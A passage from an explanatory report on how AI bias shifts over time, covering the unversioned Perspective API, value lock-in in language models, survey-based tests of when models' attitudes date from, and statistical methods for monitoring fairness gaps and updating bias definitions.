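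Jigsaw also kept retraining the model. That was reasonable, since slurs and coded language change, but the company did not number the versions or list what had changed. It announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all. A researcher who sent the same sentence a year later could get a different score without knowing why.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings. Developers use it to see whether a language model continues a sentence with something abusive. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023:

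| | Original scores | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings labelled toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Openings labelled non-toxic | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The paper reports a 49% drop in toxic openings, although these counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. Nobody outside Jigsaw can tell how much of this was an improvement, because Jigsaw has not released the old versions of the model or the annotation records. Some openings may have lost the label because the new model no longer scored harmless mentions of a group as toxic, and others because it had become worse at detecting abuse or gave lower scores overall.

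Changes to Perspective also made comparisons between language models unfair. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, ranked 37 models by how often Perspective labelled their output toxic. It scored each model's output once, when the model joined, so older entries had scores from an older and generally harsher version of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output in April 2023, only about six months after HELM began, 13 models got a different result and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its output had not changed.

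This reverses the usual problem of a frozen model in a changing world, because the texts stayed the same while the tool used to score them changed. The hypothetical hiring firm could trust its second fairness test because it had run the same test in the launch year. A platform that had used Perspective to track abuse from 2020 to 2023 could have reported a large improvement when none had occurred.

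Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It will not help users move to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore old material or check a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which preserves one version's output at one moment.

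Perspective's definition of toxicity will outlast the service, however, because Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for its competitions. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Some newer filters instead take a written definition of abuse as part of their instructions, so an operator can change the definition without retraining the filter.

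### How one filter's mistakes enter other models

Developers often filter the text they use to train language models. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google and DeepMind have reported scoring text with Perspective and removing what it flagged. If the filter wrongly flags a group's harmless writing, the new model never learns from it.

Cruder filters have the same effect. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe a large collection of web text whose creators discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words relate to sex, so the list also removes pages from online spaces that LGBTQ people built for themselves. It is especially likely to remove pages where people use a reclaimed slur in a friendly way.

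Filtering can make a word look more hostile than it is. Suppose the web has 1,000 friendly and 1,000 hostile pages that use a reclaimed word. A filter that recognises the word removes 800 of the friendly pages but only 600 of the hostile ones, because the other 400 express their hostility in coded language. The new model is trained on the remaining 200 friendly pages and 400 hostile ones, so the hostile share has risen from half to two-thirds.

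Many developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate the finished model, whereas an independent test might catch the filter's mistakes. A model that seldom mentions gay people, because the filter removed much of what they wrote, could get a better toxicity score as a result. In some research, Perspective also labeled the training data for new classifiers and was then the standard for judging them. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this circularity hides the filter's errors and passes them on. They base this on a review of published work and have not measured the size of the combined effect in any current model.

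### Value lock-in as researchers described it in 2021

Bender and colleagues raised a broader worry about language models, which they called "value-lock". Social movements deliberately change language and create new norms, but a language model learns from text collected up to a certain date. Technology built on it may therefore preserve "older, less-inclusive understandings". In one of their examples, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's volunteers wrote more articles about shootings of Black people, wrote them sooner, and returned to articles about earlier cases. A model trained before then would have learned from less coverage of these shootings.

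They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their biggest models often enough to keep up. They also thought retraining might not be enough, because a movement that the media ignore leaves little text for a model to learn from.

Later that year, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind used the term *value lock-in* for the way a model preserves the norms in its training data from one moment. They said that developers must continually update a model unless they want it to represent a particular community and time. They also feared that models could slow social change. For example, people used to call any doctor "he" by default and now also write "she" or "they". If a model keeps producing the old form and people copy it, the old form will also fill the text that trains the next model.

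Neither paper measured whether any of this was happening, and one of the premises, that models would be too expensive to replace, turned out to be wrong. The studies of attitudes discussed next, all from 2025 and 2026, include a succession of OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

### Whose attitudes, and from which years

Researchers find out which period a model reflects by asking it to predict how people in a country would answer a survey question, then comparing the prediction with real survey answers from different years. The main source of these answers is the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981.

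Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models with the three latest rounds of the survey and found that they matched the most recent round best. This is evidence against a strong form of lock-in. The match varied by country. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar.

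In a later study, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested where four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) placed 40 countries on a map of cultural values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and gender equality. When the researchers named a country but no year, the models placed it fairly close to its latest surveyed position. But the survey round that best matched each answer was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini and 7 years older for Claude.

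Part of that lag comes from the method rather than from lock-in. A model's answer can match the latest survey or an older one, but not a later one, so random errors always add to the average lag. Most of the countries had three surveys and the rest had four. Picking a survey at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 survey rounds, and the models' lags were between 0.67 and 0.97. The models did better than chance, though Claude did only slightly better. But the latest surveys were several years old, so even a model that matched them perfectly could be behind current opinion.

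The direction of the errors is also mixed. Nearly every country in the study moved towards secular and self-expression values over the period, so a model that reflected outdated values should place countries too low on both axes. Three of the four models did place them slightly too close to the traditional end, but three of the four also placed them too high on self-expression, implying more tolerance than people reported in the survey. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of earlier tests, similarly found that language models generally lean towards Western liberal values and favour self-expression over survival. The models' bias towards particular communities is therefore better established than a bias towards the past.

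In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) tested six models on individual survey questions instead of a country's overall position. They collected 10,360 cases from 72 countries in which surveys had asked the same question in an older and a newer year. When they named no year, the models' answers were closest to the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases. Picking a survey at random would select the newest half the time if there were two, and less often if there were more. The models' answers therefore seem to have no clear date, rather than an old one.

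Both studies found that models represent change poorly. Canadian attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B gave almost the same prediction for both years. Where attitudes had changed, Saha and colleagues found that a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the same year's survey in 80% to 87% of cases. Naming the year worsened predictions about as often as it improved them, although naming the older year helped where attitudes had changed most. In Daryani and colleagues' study, the models captured between 45% and 68% of the typical movement in ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction. Six other countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases.

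These failures vary by topic and region. When opinion had shifted strongly, models got the direction right 82% to 94% of the time on questions about family and life priorities, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality. In the World Values Survey data, models accurately predicted opinion in both years for 35% of the large shifts in Western countries and about 16% of those in the Middle East, North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. A company that uses a model to estimate public opinion would therefore be most likely to miss changes where it has the least other information.

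None of this directly shows which norms a model applies when it answers a user or moderates a post. A model can correctly report that most people in a country oppose something and still generate answers that favour it. The surveys also end in 2022 or 2023, so they cannot show whether models reflect later changes.

### Treating today's insults as if they had always been insults

Models may also make the opposite error to lock-in and apply present norms to the past. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) set out to list English words that had gained an insulting sense while keeping a harmless one, such as "snowflake", "ratchet" and "curry". They expected language models to judge this history unreliably and designed their method accordingly. Their reason, taken from earlier work, was that models tend to assume a word that is offensive today always was, because most training text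 is recent and developers train models to be cautious about offensive language. They did not measure this tendency themselves.

The researchers took 21,263 candidates from lists of offensive words and checked how often each appeared in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. To stop a model from relying on a word's current reputation, they hid the word, showed only its dictionary definitions, and asked whether at least one was offensive and at least one was not. They then had two Gemini 3 models judge the remaining 522 words, once as a linguist of the early twentieth century and once as a modern one. A word judged offensive in only one of these roles had probably changed.

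The researchers ran each of the two models ten times, and the answers varied widely. Two runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words they picked out, and runs of different models agreed on about 5%. The researchers kept the 23 words that both models had found at least once, then removed four by hand. Because agreement was so low, a single answer from these models about whether a word was offensive a century ago is unreliable. The low agreement does not show that the errors mostly run in one direction.

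All 19 words on the final list went from harmless to insulting. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because old newspapers rarely printed slurs and the modern posts come largely from extremist forums. The list therefore cannot test whether models detect when a group reclaims a word.

If models have this bias, it could lead to unfair decisions about old posts and documents. A platform that runs a new filter over its archive could punish a user for a word that was harmless when she wrote it. A developer who cleans historical text for training could delete ordinary sentences about tools and food, leaving the next model with even fewer examples of what the words used to mean.

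### How far later training changes a model's values

Bender and colleagues thought that developers might use *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of further training, to update a model without retraining it from scratch. Developers now fine-tune almost every language model before release. They first train the model to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*), then often train it on pairs of answers in which people or another model have marked the better one (*preference training*).

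*Value Drifts* (2025) traced how a model's stance on value questions changes during these stages. The example answers had the largest effect, and the values the model learned from them largely persisted through later training. Preference training with widely used datasets changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers tend to express similar values. If both answers to a question about immigration take the same position but the preferred one is clearer, the model learns to be clearer. Preference training did shift the model's values when the two answers differed strongly in theirs.

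A developer can therefore change the values a language model learned from its original web text, and at far lower cost than Bender and colleagues feared, if the new examples express different values. A routine update that only improves style or accuracy will probably leave those values unchanged.

This also moves the risk to a much smaller set of texts. The example answers reflect what the people who wrote or chose them considered offensive or fair at the time. A developer who reuses the answers for each new model can carry those views forward for years, even if the web text is up to date.

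## Checking data and fairness gaps while a system runs

Monitoring starts with records of when the training data was produced. Without them, a developer who reuses old example answers may not know when people wrote them, and a developer who uses data on loans, arrests or operations may not know how old those cases are. The organisation then compares the people it now serves with the people in its data, measures performance for each group, sets an alarm to flag changes and names someone to respond. At each step it can miss a real change or react to one that never happened.

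### The comparison population and the age of the data

An organisation has to choose a population to compare its current users with, and the choice affects what it can find. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a lender's training data, 10% of its applicants and 20% of adults in the region. Comparing applicants with the training data shows no gap, but comparing them with the region's adults shows that members of the minority apply less often than other people.

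The comparison population should also stay fixed. If the group's share of applicants rises one percentage point a quarter, from 10% to 20%, a lender that compares each quarter with the previous one will never see a change of more than one point.

The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness as a contextual and multi-valent concept* recommends keeping a "dataset factsheet" from an early stage of a project. The factsheet records where the data came from, how staff processed them, and whether the team judges them recent and representative enough. The most useful dates to record are those of the events, because a file saved in 2025 may contain loans from 2015. The records also get older while the model is in use. A model trained on records from 2018 to 2022 and still running in 2030 relies partly on information that is 12 years old.

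An organisation can set an age limit for its data. Testing records that exceed the limit works better than deleting them automatically, because old records sometimes still help.

### Comparing group shares

Banks commonly check for population changes with the *population stability index* (PSI). For each category of a feature, such as an age band, they compare its share of the old population with its share of the new one:

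$$\text{PSI} = \sum (\text{new share} - \text{old share}) \times \ln\frac{\text{new share}}{\text{old share}}.$$

The usual rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change and 0.25 or more as a substantial one, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to checking medical data, sets the upper level at 0.2.

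The index can miss a large change in a small group. If a minority grows from 10% to 20% of applicants, everyone else shrinks from 90% to 80%, and

$$\text{PSI} = 0.10 \times \ln\frac{0.20}{0.10} + (-0.10) \times \ln\frac{0.80}{0.90} = 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.081.$$

The minority group has doubled, but the index is still below the first warning level. The group would have to reach about 21% to trigger a warning. A smaller group could grow from 1% to 5% and raise the index to only 0.07.

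Other measures that du Pisanie and colleagues review give a different picture of the same change:

| Measure | Result when a group grows from 10% to 20% | Suggested warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 0.081 | 0.1 |
| Largest relative change in any category | 100% | 20% in one published example |
| Weighted effect size (change relative to the natural spread) | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Overlap between the old and new populations | 90% | None |

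Measuring the largest relative change is the simplest way to catch a category that has doubled, but it can raise false alarms about very small categories. In one simulation, an income band grew by chance from about 3% of customers to 3.7%, a relative change of 24%. An organisation should therefore look at the number of people in each group as well as the relative change.

Ordinary significance tests can flag trivial changes when a bank has very many customers. With 100,000 customers, a rise in the share of men from 50% to 50.5% gives a *P*-value of 0.15%, although hardly any lender would consider the change important.

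Even a perfect comparison of group shares would not have helped the hypothetical hiring firm, because women were half of its applicants in both years but their qualifications changed. The firm could have detected this change by calculating the index separately for each sex. Suppose 80% of female applicants had a degree at launch and 50% have one now, while the figure for men is still 80%. The index for having a degree is 0.42 among women, well above the level for a substantial change, but only 0.12 among all applicants. If only a fifth of applicants were women, the overall index would be 0.02.

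### Measuring performance when groups are small

The organisation has to measure performance by group, using a measure that suits the decision, because changes in the population don't show whether the model's decisions have become less fair. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) compares several uses of medical scores. For a sepsis alarm, it prioritises the share of cases missed in each group, because delayed treatment can kill. Calibration matters more for the predicted risk of death in intensive care, because doctors use the number itself, for instance when they discuss treatment with a family.

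Whichever measure it chooses, the organisation needs enough cases. Only people who truly have the outcome count towards sensitivity, so a group of several thousand patients may contribute fewer than a hundred useful cases. With $n$ such cases and a sensitivity of $s$, the 95% interval is approximately

$$s \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

For 100 cases and a sensitivity of 0.8, that is 8 percentage points either way. Comparing two groups is harder because both figures are uncertain. The last column of the table gives the true gap that a standard test would detect four times out of five:

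| Positive cases in each group | 95% interval around a sensitivity of 80% | Gap the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 32 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | 16 points |
| 400 | ±4 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 5 points |

A hospital with 100 positive cases a year in each group has 25 a quarter, so its quarterly checks would usually miss a 20-point gap like the hiring firm's. Pooling four quarters would halve the width of the confidence interval but delay the warning.

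An organisation can also schedule checks by the number of new people rather than by the month. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients in New York that checked their calibration on the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones. This worked well for patients as a whole, but a group that made up 5% of patients would contribute only 100 people to each check, and only some of those would have died.

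Even a national health system can have too few cases to measure a fairness gap precisely. Davis and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.4 to 34.4 points for the initial gap in sensitivity between men and women in the VA's pneumonia model, so the true gap could have been very small or very large.

Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller. If a tenth of 1,000 positive cases are Black patients and a tenth are uninsured, there may be only about ten uninsured Black patients. Roy and colleagues' artificial data had 12,000 patients for each disease, but the smallest combined group had only 30 people in the test data. When they combined race with insurance, the smallest group had an average of three positive cases, and by their formula the smallest detectable gap was 102 percentage points. No gap can exceed 100, so the test could not have found any difference in that group.

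A finding of "no significant gap" may therefore mean only that the sample was too small. The same researchers found an average gap of 11 points between age groups across 16 diseases. The gap was not significant for any of the diseases, but the smallest gap they could reliably have detected was 33 points. They recommend publishing the smallest detectable gap beside each result.

### Late outcomes and missing group data

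An organisation can compare selection rates on the day it makes its decisions, but it can measure sensitivity or calibration only once it knows the outcomes. du Pisanie and colleagues say that banks usually define default as three missed payments within 12 months. A check of either measure in December 2026 can therefore cover only loans made by December 2025. In the meantime, banks use stability measures as an early warning.

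Including newer loans would distort the result. A borrower can default within a few months, but the bank must wait the full 12 months to know that a borrower has not defaulted, so defaults would be overrepresented among recent loans with known outcomes. If more borrowers from one group had applied recently, that group would appear riskier than it is. The bank can avoid this by comparing only loans that are at least 12 months old.

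Many organisations also lack reliable data on race or sex. A model can leave out a characteristic that its owner still records for testing. The VA surgery models did not use race, and Davis and colleagues could measure racial gaps only because hospital records contained patients' self-reported race. Some lenders conclude that they shouldn't hold such data because they usually can't use it in a credit score. To reduce the risk of misuse, an organisation can store the data separately and give access only to the people who run fairness tests.

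If some people don't state their ethnicity, the measured gap between groups may be smaller or larger than the true gap. Suppose 70% of a group's suitable applicants stated their ethnicity, and the model accepted 80% of them, which gives a sensitivity of 80%. If the model rejected all of the other 30%, its true sensitivity for the group would be 56%, and if it accepted them all, the figure would be 86%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much the result depends on people the test leaves out.

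Some organisations guess ethnicity from names and addresses instead. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. If 80% of the people labelled as group A belong to it, and 90% of those labelled as group B belong to that one, the measured gap is

$$(0.8 + 0.9 - 1) \times \text{true gap} = 0.7 \times \text{true gap}.$$

A true gap of 10 points would appear as 7 if the model treated correctly and wrongly labelled members of a group alike. But a lending model that uses postcodes could treat minority applicants who live in mostly minority areas differently from those who live elsewhere, and address-based guesses most often mislabel the ones who live elsewhere.

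When a new category is added, such as the American one for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The stability index becomes infinite because it divides by the category's old share, which is zero. An organisation that keeps people's original answers can calculate its figures under both sets of categories for a year or two to separate the effect of the new categories from any real change.

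### Adaptive windowing

Someone still has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. *Drift detectors* are programs that make this decision continuously. One of the best known is adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007. It works on a stream of results, such as 1 for each wrong decision and 0 for each correct one:

1. It adds the newest result to a list of recent results, called the window.
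2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points, and compares the error rates of the two parts.
3. If the difference at any split exceeds a limit, it raises an alarm and discards the older part.
4. Otherwise it keeps the whole window and waits for the next result.

The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. In the original version, the limit is

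$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two parts, $n$ is their total, and $\delta$ controls the risk of a false alarm. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 2,000 results in each part, the error rate has to change by 8 percentage points. With 1,000 in each part it has to change by 11 points, and with 100 by 31 points. Most software uses a tighter limit, but small groups still need a much larger change to set off the alarm.

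The VA surgery study used a version of ADWIN to detect drift. After an alarm, data from the recent patients remaining in the detector's window was also used to recalibrate the model. Two of the readmission model's updates came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

Tests of ADWIN on other data are mixed. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared ten detectors on 16 data streams. ADWIN caught the largest share of changes and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. A detector called DDM raised fewer false alarms but responded more slowly. On one stream with gradual changes, monitored through a simple model, the difference was large:

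| Detector | Changes missed | Average delay, in observations | Average interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 40% | 518 | 9,728 |
| DDM | 70% | 2,689 | 238,456 |

The figures differed with other models, and in one case DDM raised false alarms more often than ADWIN. Detectors generally did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones, which is a serious limitation for fairness monitoring because differences between generations build up over years.

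*What Changed?* (2026) reports that the change detector ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one artificial stream after the researchers had tuned it to raise no false alarms on stable data. The tuned detectors also raised alarms when only the mix of inputs had changed and the model did not need retraining. None of these tests measured fairness gaps, so they don't show how well the detectors would protect a minority.

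### A fairness test that permits constant checking

A standard statistical test assumes that someone collects a fixed amount of data and tests it once, but monitoring repeats the test as new data arrives. If a company tests a perfectly fair model every quarter at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed a test that an organisation can check after every decision. It works like a gambler who bets that the model is unfair. She starts with 1 dollar. In each round she takes one person from each group, for example a suitable man and a suitable woman, and bets part of her money on the difference between the model's decisions:

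$$\text{new wealth} = \text{old wealth} \times \left(1 + \lambda\,(\hat{Y}_{\text{man}} - \hat{Y}_{\text{woman}})\right).$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and $\lambda$ is her stake. With a stake of 0.2, she has 1.20 dollars if the model accepts only the man and 0.80 if it accepts only the woman. If it accepts both or rejects both, her wealth doesn't change. She sets each stake before seeing the decisions, using a rule based on the results of earlier rounds. A negative stake is a bet that the model favours women.

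If the model is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts with 1 dollar then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The organisation can therefore treat reaching 20 dollars as an alarm, and the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% however often it checks.

If the model is unfair, the bettor's wealth tends to grow. Suppose the model accepts 80% of suitable men and 60% of suitable women, as the hiring firm's model did after ten years. With the best possible stake and typical growth, she would reach 20 dollars after about 64 pairs. This would take about 225 pairs if the gap were 10 percentage points, and about 840 if it were 5. The real test is somewhat slower because the best stake has to be learned along the way. Small gaps still take many cases to detect, but the organisation can stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

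Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated standard tests on credit, census and insurance data. The betting test kept false alarms within the chosen limit and was almost always the fastest method at a given false alarm rate. Uncorrected standard tests were occasionally faster, but only with false alarm rates of about half or more. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting test's false alarms still stayed within the limit, but even the corrected standard tests sometimes exceeded it.

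Few real models are exactly fair at launch, so a test for any gap at all would eventually raise an alarm about almost every system. The organisation can instead test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. The test then places imaginary bets in two separate games, one for each direction of unfairness, and raises an alarm when the starting money in either game has grown 40-fold. It can still miss a gap that opens and then closes again. To compare sensitivity between groups, the organisation also has to wait for outcomes and know which group each person belongs to.

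An alarm shows that a gap exists but not how large it is. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update an estimate of the gap, with a margin of error, after each event. The tool *FairMon* (2026) plots such measures over time and marks violations of a chosen limit, which may be more useful than an alarm alone to staff deciding how urgent a problem is.

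### Who responds to an alarm

An organisation that checks more groups will tend to get more false alarms. Five group comparisons on three measures every quarter make 60 tests a year. At the 5% significance level, these would produce three false alarms a year on average, even if nothing had changed. Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

Roy and colleagues concluded that an alarm threshold tuned on one population may not work on another, so copying another organisation's setting may not help. They tested a monitor that adds up how far a fairness gap exceeds its usual level in successive batches of 1,200 artificial patients. At their reference setting, it raised 27 false alarms and missed eight shifts that they had built into the data. The errors depended much more on which random population they had generated than on which disease the model predicted.

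Some alarms are triggered by changes in the data that don't reflect changes in people's lives. Suppose a credit score treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry, and those who already had two appear riskier. Someone who knows the business could spot the cause quickly, whereas an automatic update might build the mistake into the next model.

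Each alarm needs a named person who knows how to investigate it and has the authority to pause the system. The organisation should also decide in advance how to respond to each level of alarm. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) describes a rule under which a small change in the data leads to no action, a moderate change leads to recalibration if calibration has become poor, and a large change leads to retraining. On 1.35 million loans, this kind of rule cut the cost of updates by about 73% compared with retraining every year, and only modestly reduced the model's ability to rank borrowers.

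That saving is probably overstated, because Rahman and Tabassum chose the alarm levels using data from all nine years of the test. A lender would have to set them without data from later years. Their rule also compares each year only with the one before, so it could miss slow changes. It reacts only to overall performance. A lender could add a fairness gap as another trigger, but nobody has shown how well the rule would then work.

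Organisations sometimes have to act before they understand the cause of a problem. Davis and colleagues describe a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic, and its users then temporarily switched it off. Switching a model off can also harm patients, so the person in charge needs a fallback, such as an older score or a manual check.

### How common monitoring by group is

Recent research suggests indirectly that few organisations do all of this. Roy and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most evaluations of clinical models include group results inconsistently and rarely track fairness over time. They based this judgment on published research, and many companies and hospitals don't publish their internal checks. Neither their study nor Davis and colleagues' surveyed organisations, so neither shows what share monitor results by group.

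The American College of Surgeons has repeatedly updated the surgical risk calculator that the VA models imitated, and it retrains a related model for comparing hospitals every six months. But according to Davis and colleagues, the College has not used fairness between groups to decide when to update or to judge whether an update was an improvement.

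## Keeping the working definition of bias up to date

Every check in the previous section relies on an existing definition of bias and can't show whether that definition is out of date. The hiring firm can compare men with women every quarter for twenty years and never learn that it rejects half of its suitable applicants over fifty. A platform that tests its filter on labels from 2020 learns only whether the filter's decisions still match the judgments of the 2020 annotators. More data makes such a test more precise but doesn't bring it up to date. A drift detector also misses a change in public opinion, because the change doesn't affect the measured error rate.

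An organisation has to rely on people, such as lawmakers, users who complain or staff who follow the debate, to learn that the definition of bias has changed. It then needs a way to change its test for bias, and usually its model too.

### Dated versions

The hiring firm's working definition could be that men and women who would do the job well have chances of acceptance within 5 percentage points of each other. This definition specifies the groups, the measure and the tolerance. When the law changes, the firm writes a second version that also compares applicants over and under fifty, and records the date, the reason and who approved it. Staff note the version number beside every test result. Someone reviewing the records later can then tell whether the firm decided against testing for age or never considered it.

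A well-documented public example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its language models to behave. It covers far more than bias but includes rules on fairness and objectivity. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list and summarize revisions dated September, October and December 2025 and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text.

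The latest revision, of 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the revision also dropped most style rules and added guidance on following social norms. This guidance is only as current as the model's information about those norms, and the survey studies described earlier found that models often lack a clear reference date.

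Dated versions let outsiders check how much changed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, despite the new structure. Users of Perspective API couldn't compare versions this way, because Jigsaw retrained it without numbering them. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in hard cases. Borderline examples are likewise more useful than flagrant ones in a definition of bias.

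Rewriting the definition does not change the model. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, and it said in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues noted in *SpecEval* (September 2025) that nobody had systematically audited whether models follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI has since released tests for its own rules. For each version, an organisation should therefore record the date of the new definition and the date its system first passed a test based on it.

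### Relabelling a sample

An organisation can measure the effect of a new definition by applying it to old cases and counting the labels that change. Suppose a platform's annotators labelled 200 of 1,000 posts as abusive in 2020. The platform's new definition adds a coded insult and no longer treats a reclaimed slur as abusive when people use it about themselves. When annotators relabel the posts, 40 change from abusive to harmless, including 30 written by LGBT people. Another 10, all by other authors, change from harmless to abusive.

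The filter had flagged 36 of the 40 posts that are now harmless (27 of the 30 by LGBT authors) and only one of the ten that are now abusive:

| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts the filter flags | 160 of 200 (80%) | 125 of 170 (74%) |
| Harmless posts by LGBT authors it flags | 3 of 60 (5%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Harmless posts by other authors it flags | 37 of 740 (5%) | 45 of 740 (6%) |

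Only 5% of the labels flipped, but the gap in false positive rates rose from zero to 27 percentage points because most of the flips were in one small group. The platform would have missed this if it had counted only the total number of flips. The estimate for LGBT authors is still rough, with a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. To narrow it, the platform could relabel more posts that contain the affected words, as long as it also keeps a random sample to catch unexpected effects.

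Some flips have nothing to do with the definition, since two annotators often disagree about a post even when they follow the same rules. The platform can measure this by having a second team apply the *old* definition to the same posts. If that team changes 30 labels, 50 flips under the new definition are much weaker evidence that the new definition matters. The direction of the flips also helps, because careless errors tend to go both ways, while a stricter or looser rule changes labels mostly in one direction.

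Relabelling is useful where labels depend on judgment. Recorded deaths do not, so a hospital that uses them as labels would instead sort its old results by new groups or calculate a new measure. Either way, the exercise also identifies people whom the old standard treated badly. An organisation needs to know who they are if it wants to correct past decisions, as the transplant hospitals did.

### Giving the definition to a language model

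A filter whose language model receives a written definition of hate speech with each post doesn't need retraining when the definition changes. However, the model may still classify posts using the concept of hate speech it learned in training instead of the new definition.

Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested how much the supplied definition matters. They collected 25 published definitions of six concepts and gave them to three models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model labelled the same texts under every competing definition of a concept, answering yes, no or undecided. For two definitions $d$ and $d'$, the disagreement is

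$$\delta(d,d') = \frac{\text{texts that get different labels under } d \text{ and } d'}{\text{texts labelled under both}}.$$

*Definition sensitivity* is the average of this over all pairs of competing definitions. The researchers also reworded some definitions without changing their rules and measured the disagreement between the wordings, which they call the *paraphrase floor*. If a model really uses the definition, changing the rule should change more labels than changing the wording. It did so for every concept and every model. The table gives the range across the three models:

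| Concept | Competing definitions | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |

Disagreement ranged from 2.9% to 61.0% between definitions and from 1.4% to 22.2% between rewordings. Both upper figures come from Sonnet's labels for fake news, which were unreliable because Sonnet received the texts in batches of up to 50 and tended to give a whole batch the same label. When the researchers resubmitted one batch with the same instructions, all 50 labels changed. Without Sonnet's fake news labels, the highest figures are 53.7% and 15.2%. A platform that uses a model to label posts should probably submit them one at a time.

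Changing the definition had the least effect on labels for hate speech, the concept that matters most for moderation. The sample contained too little hate speech to show whether this is because models apply a fixed concept of it regardless of the instructions. The 600 texts came at random from a public dataset, and no model labelled more than 3.3% of them hateful under any definition. Most texts were harmless by every standard, so their labels would not be expected to change. For protest and assassination, by contrast, the researchers had deliberately included borderline cases.

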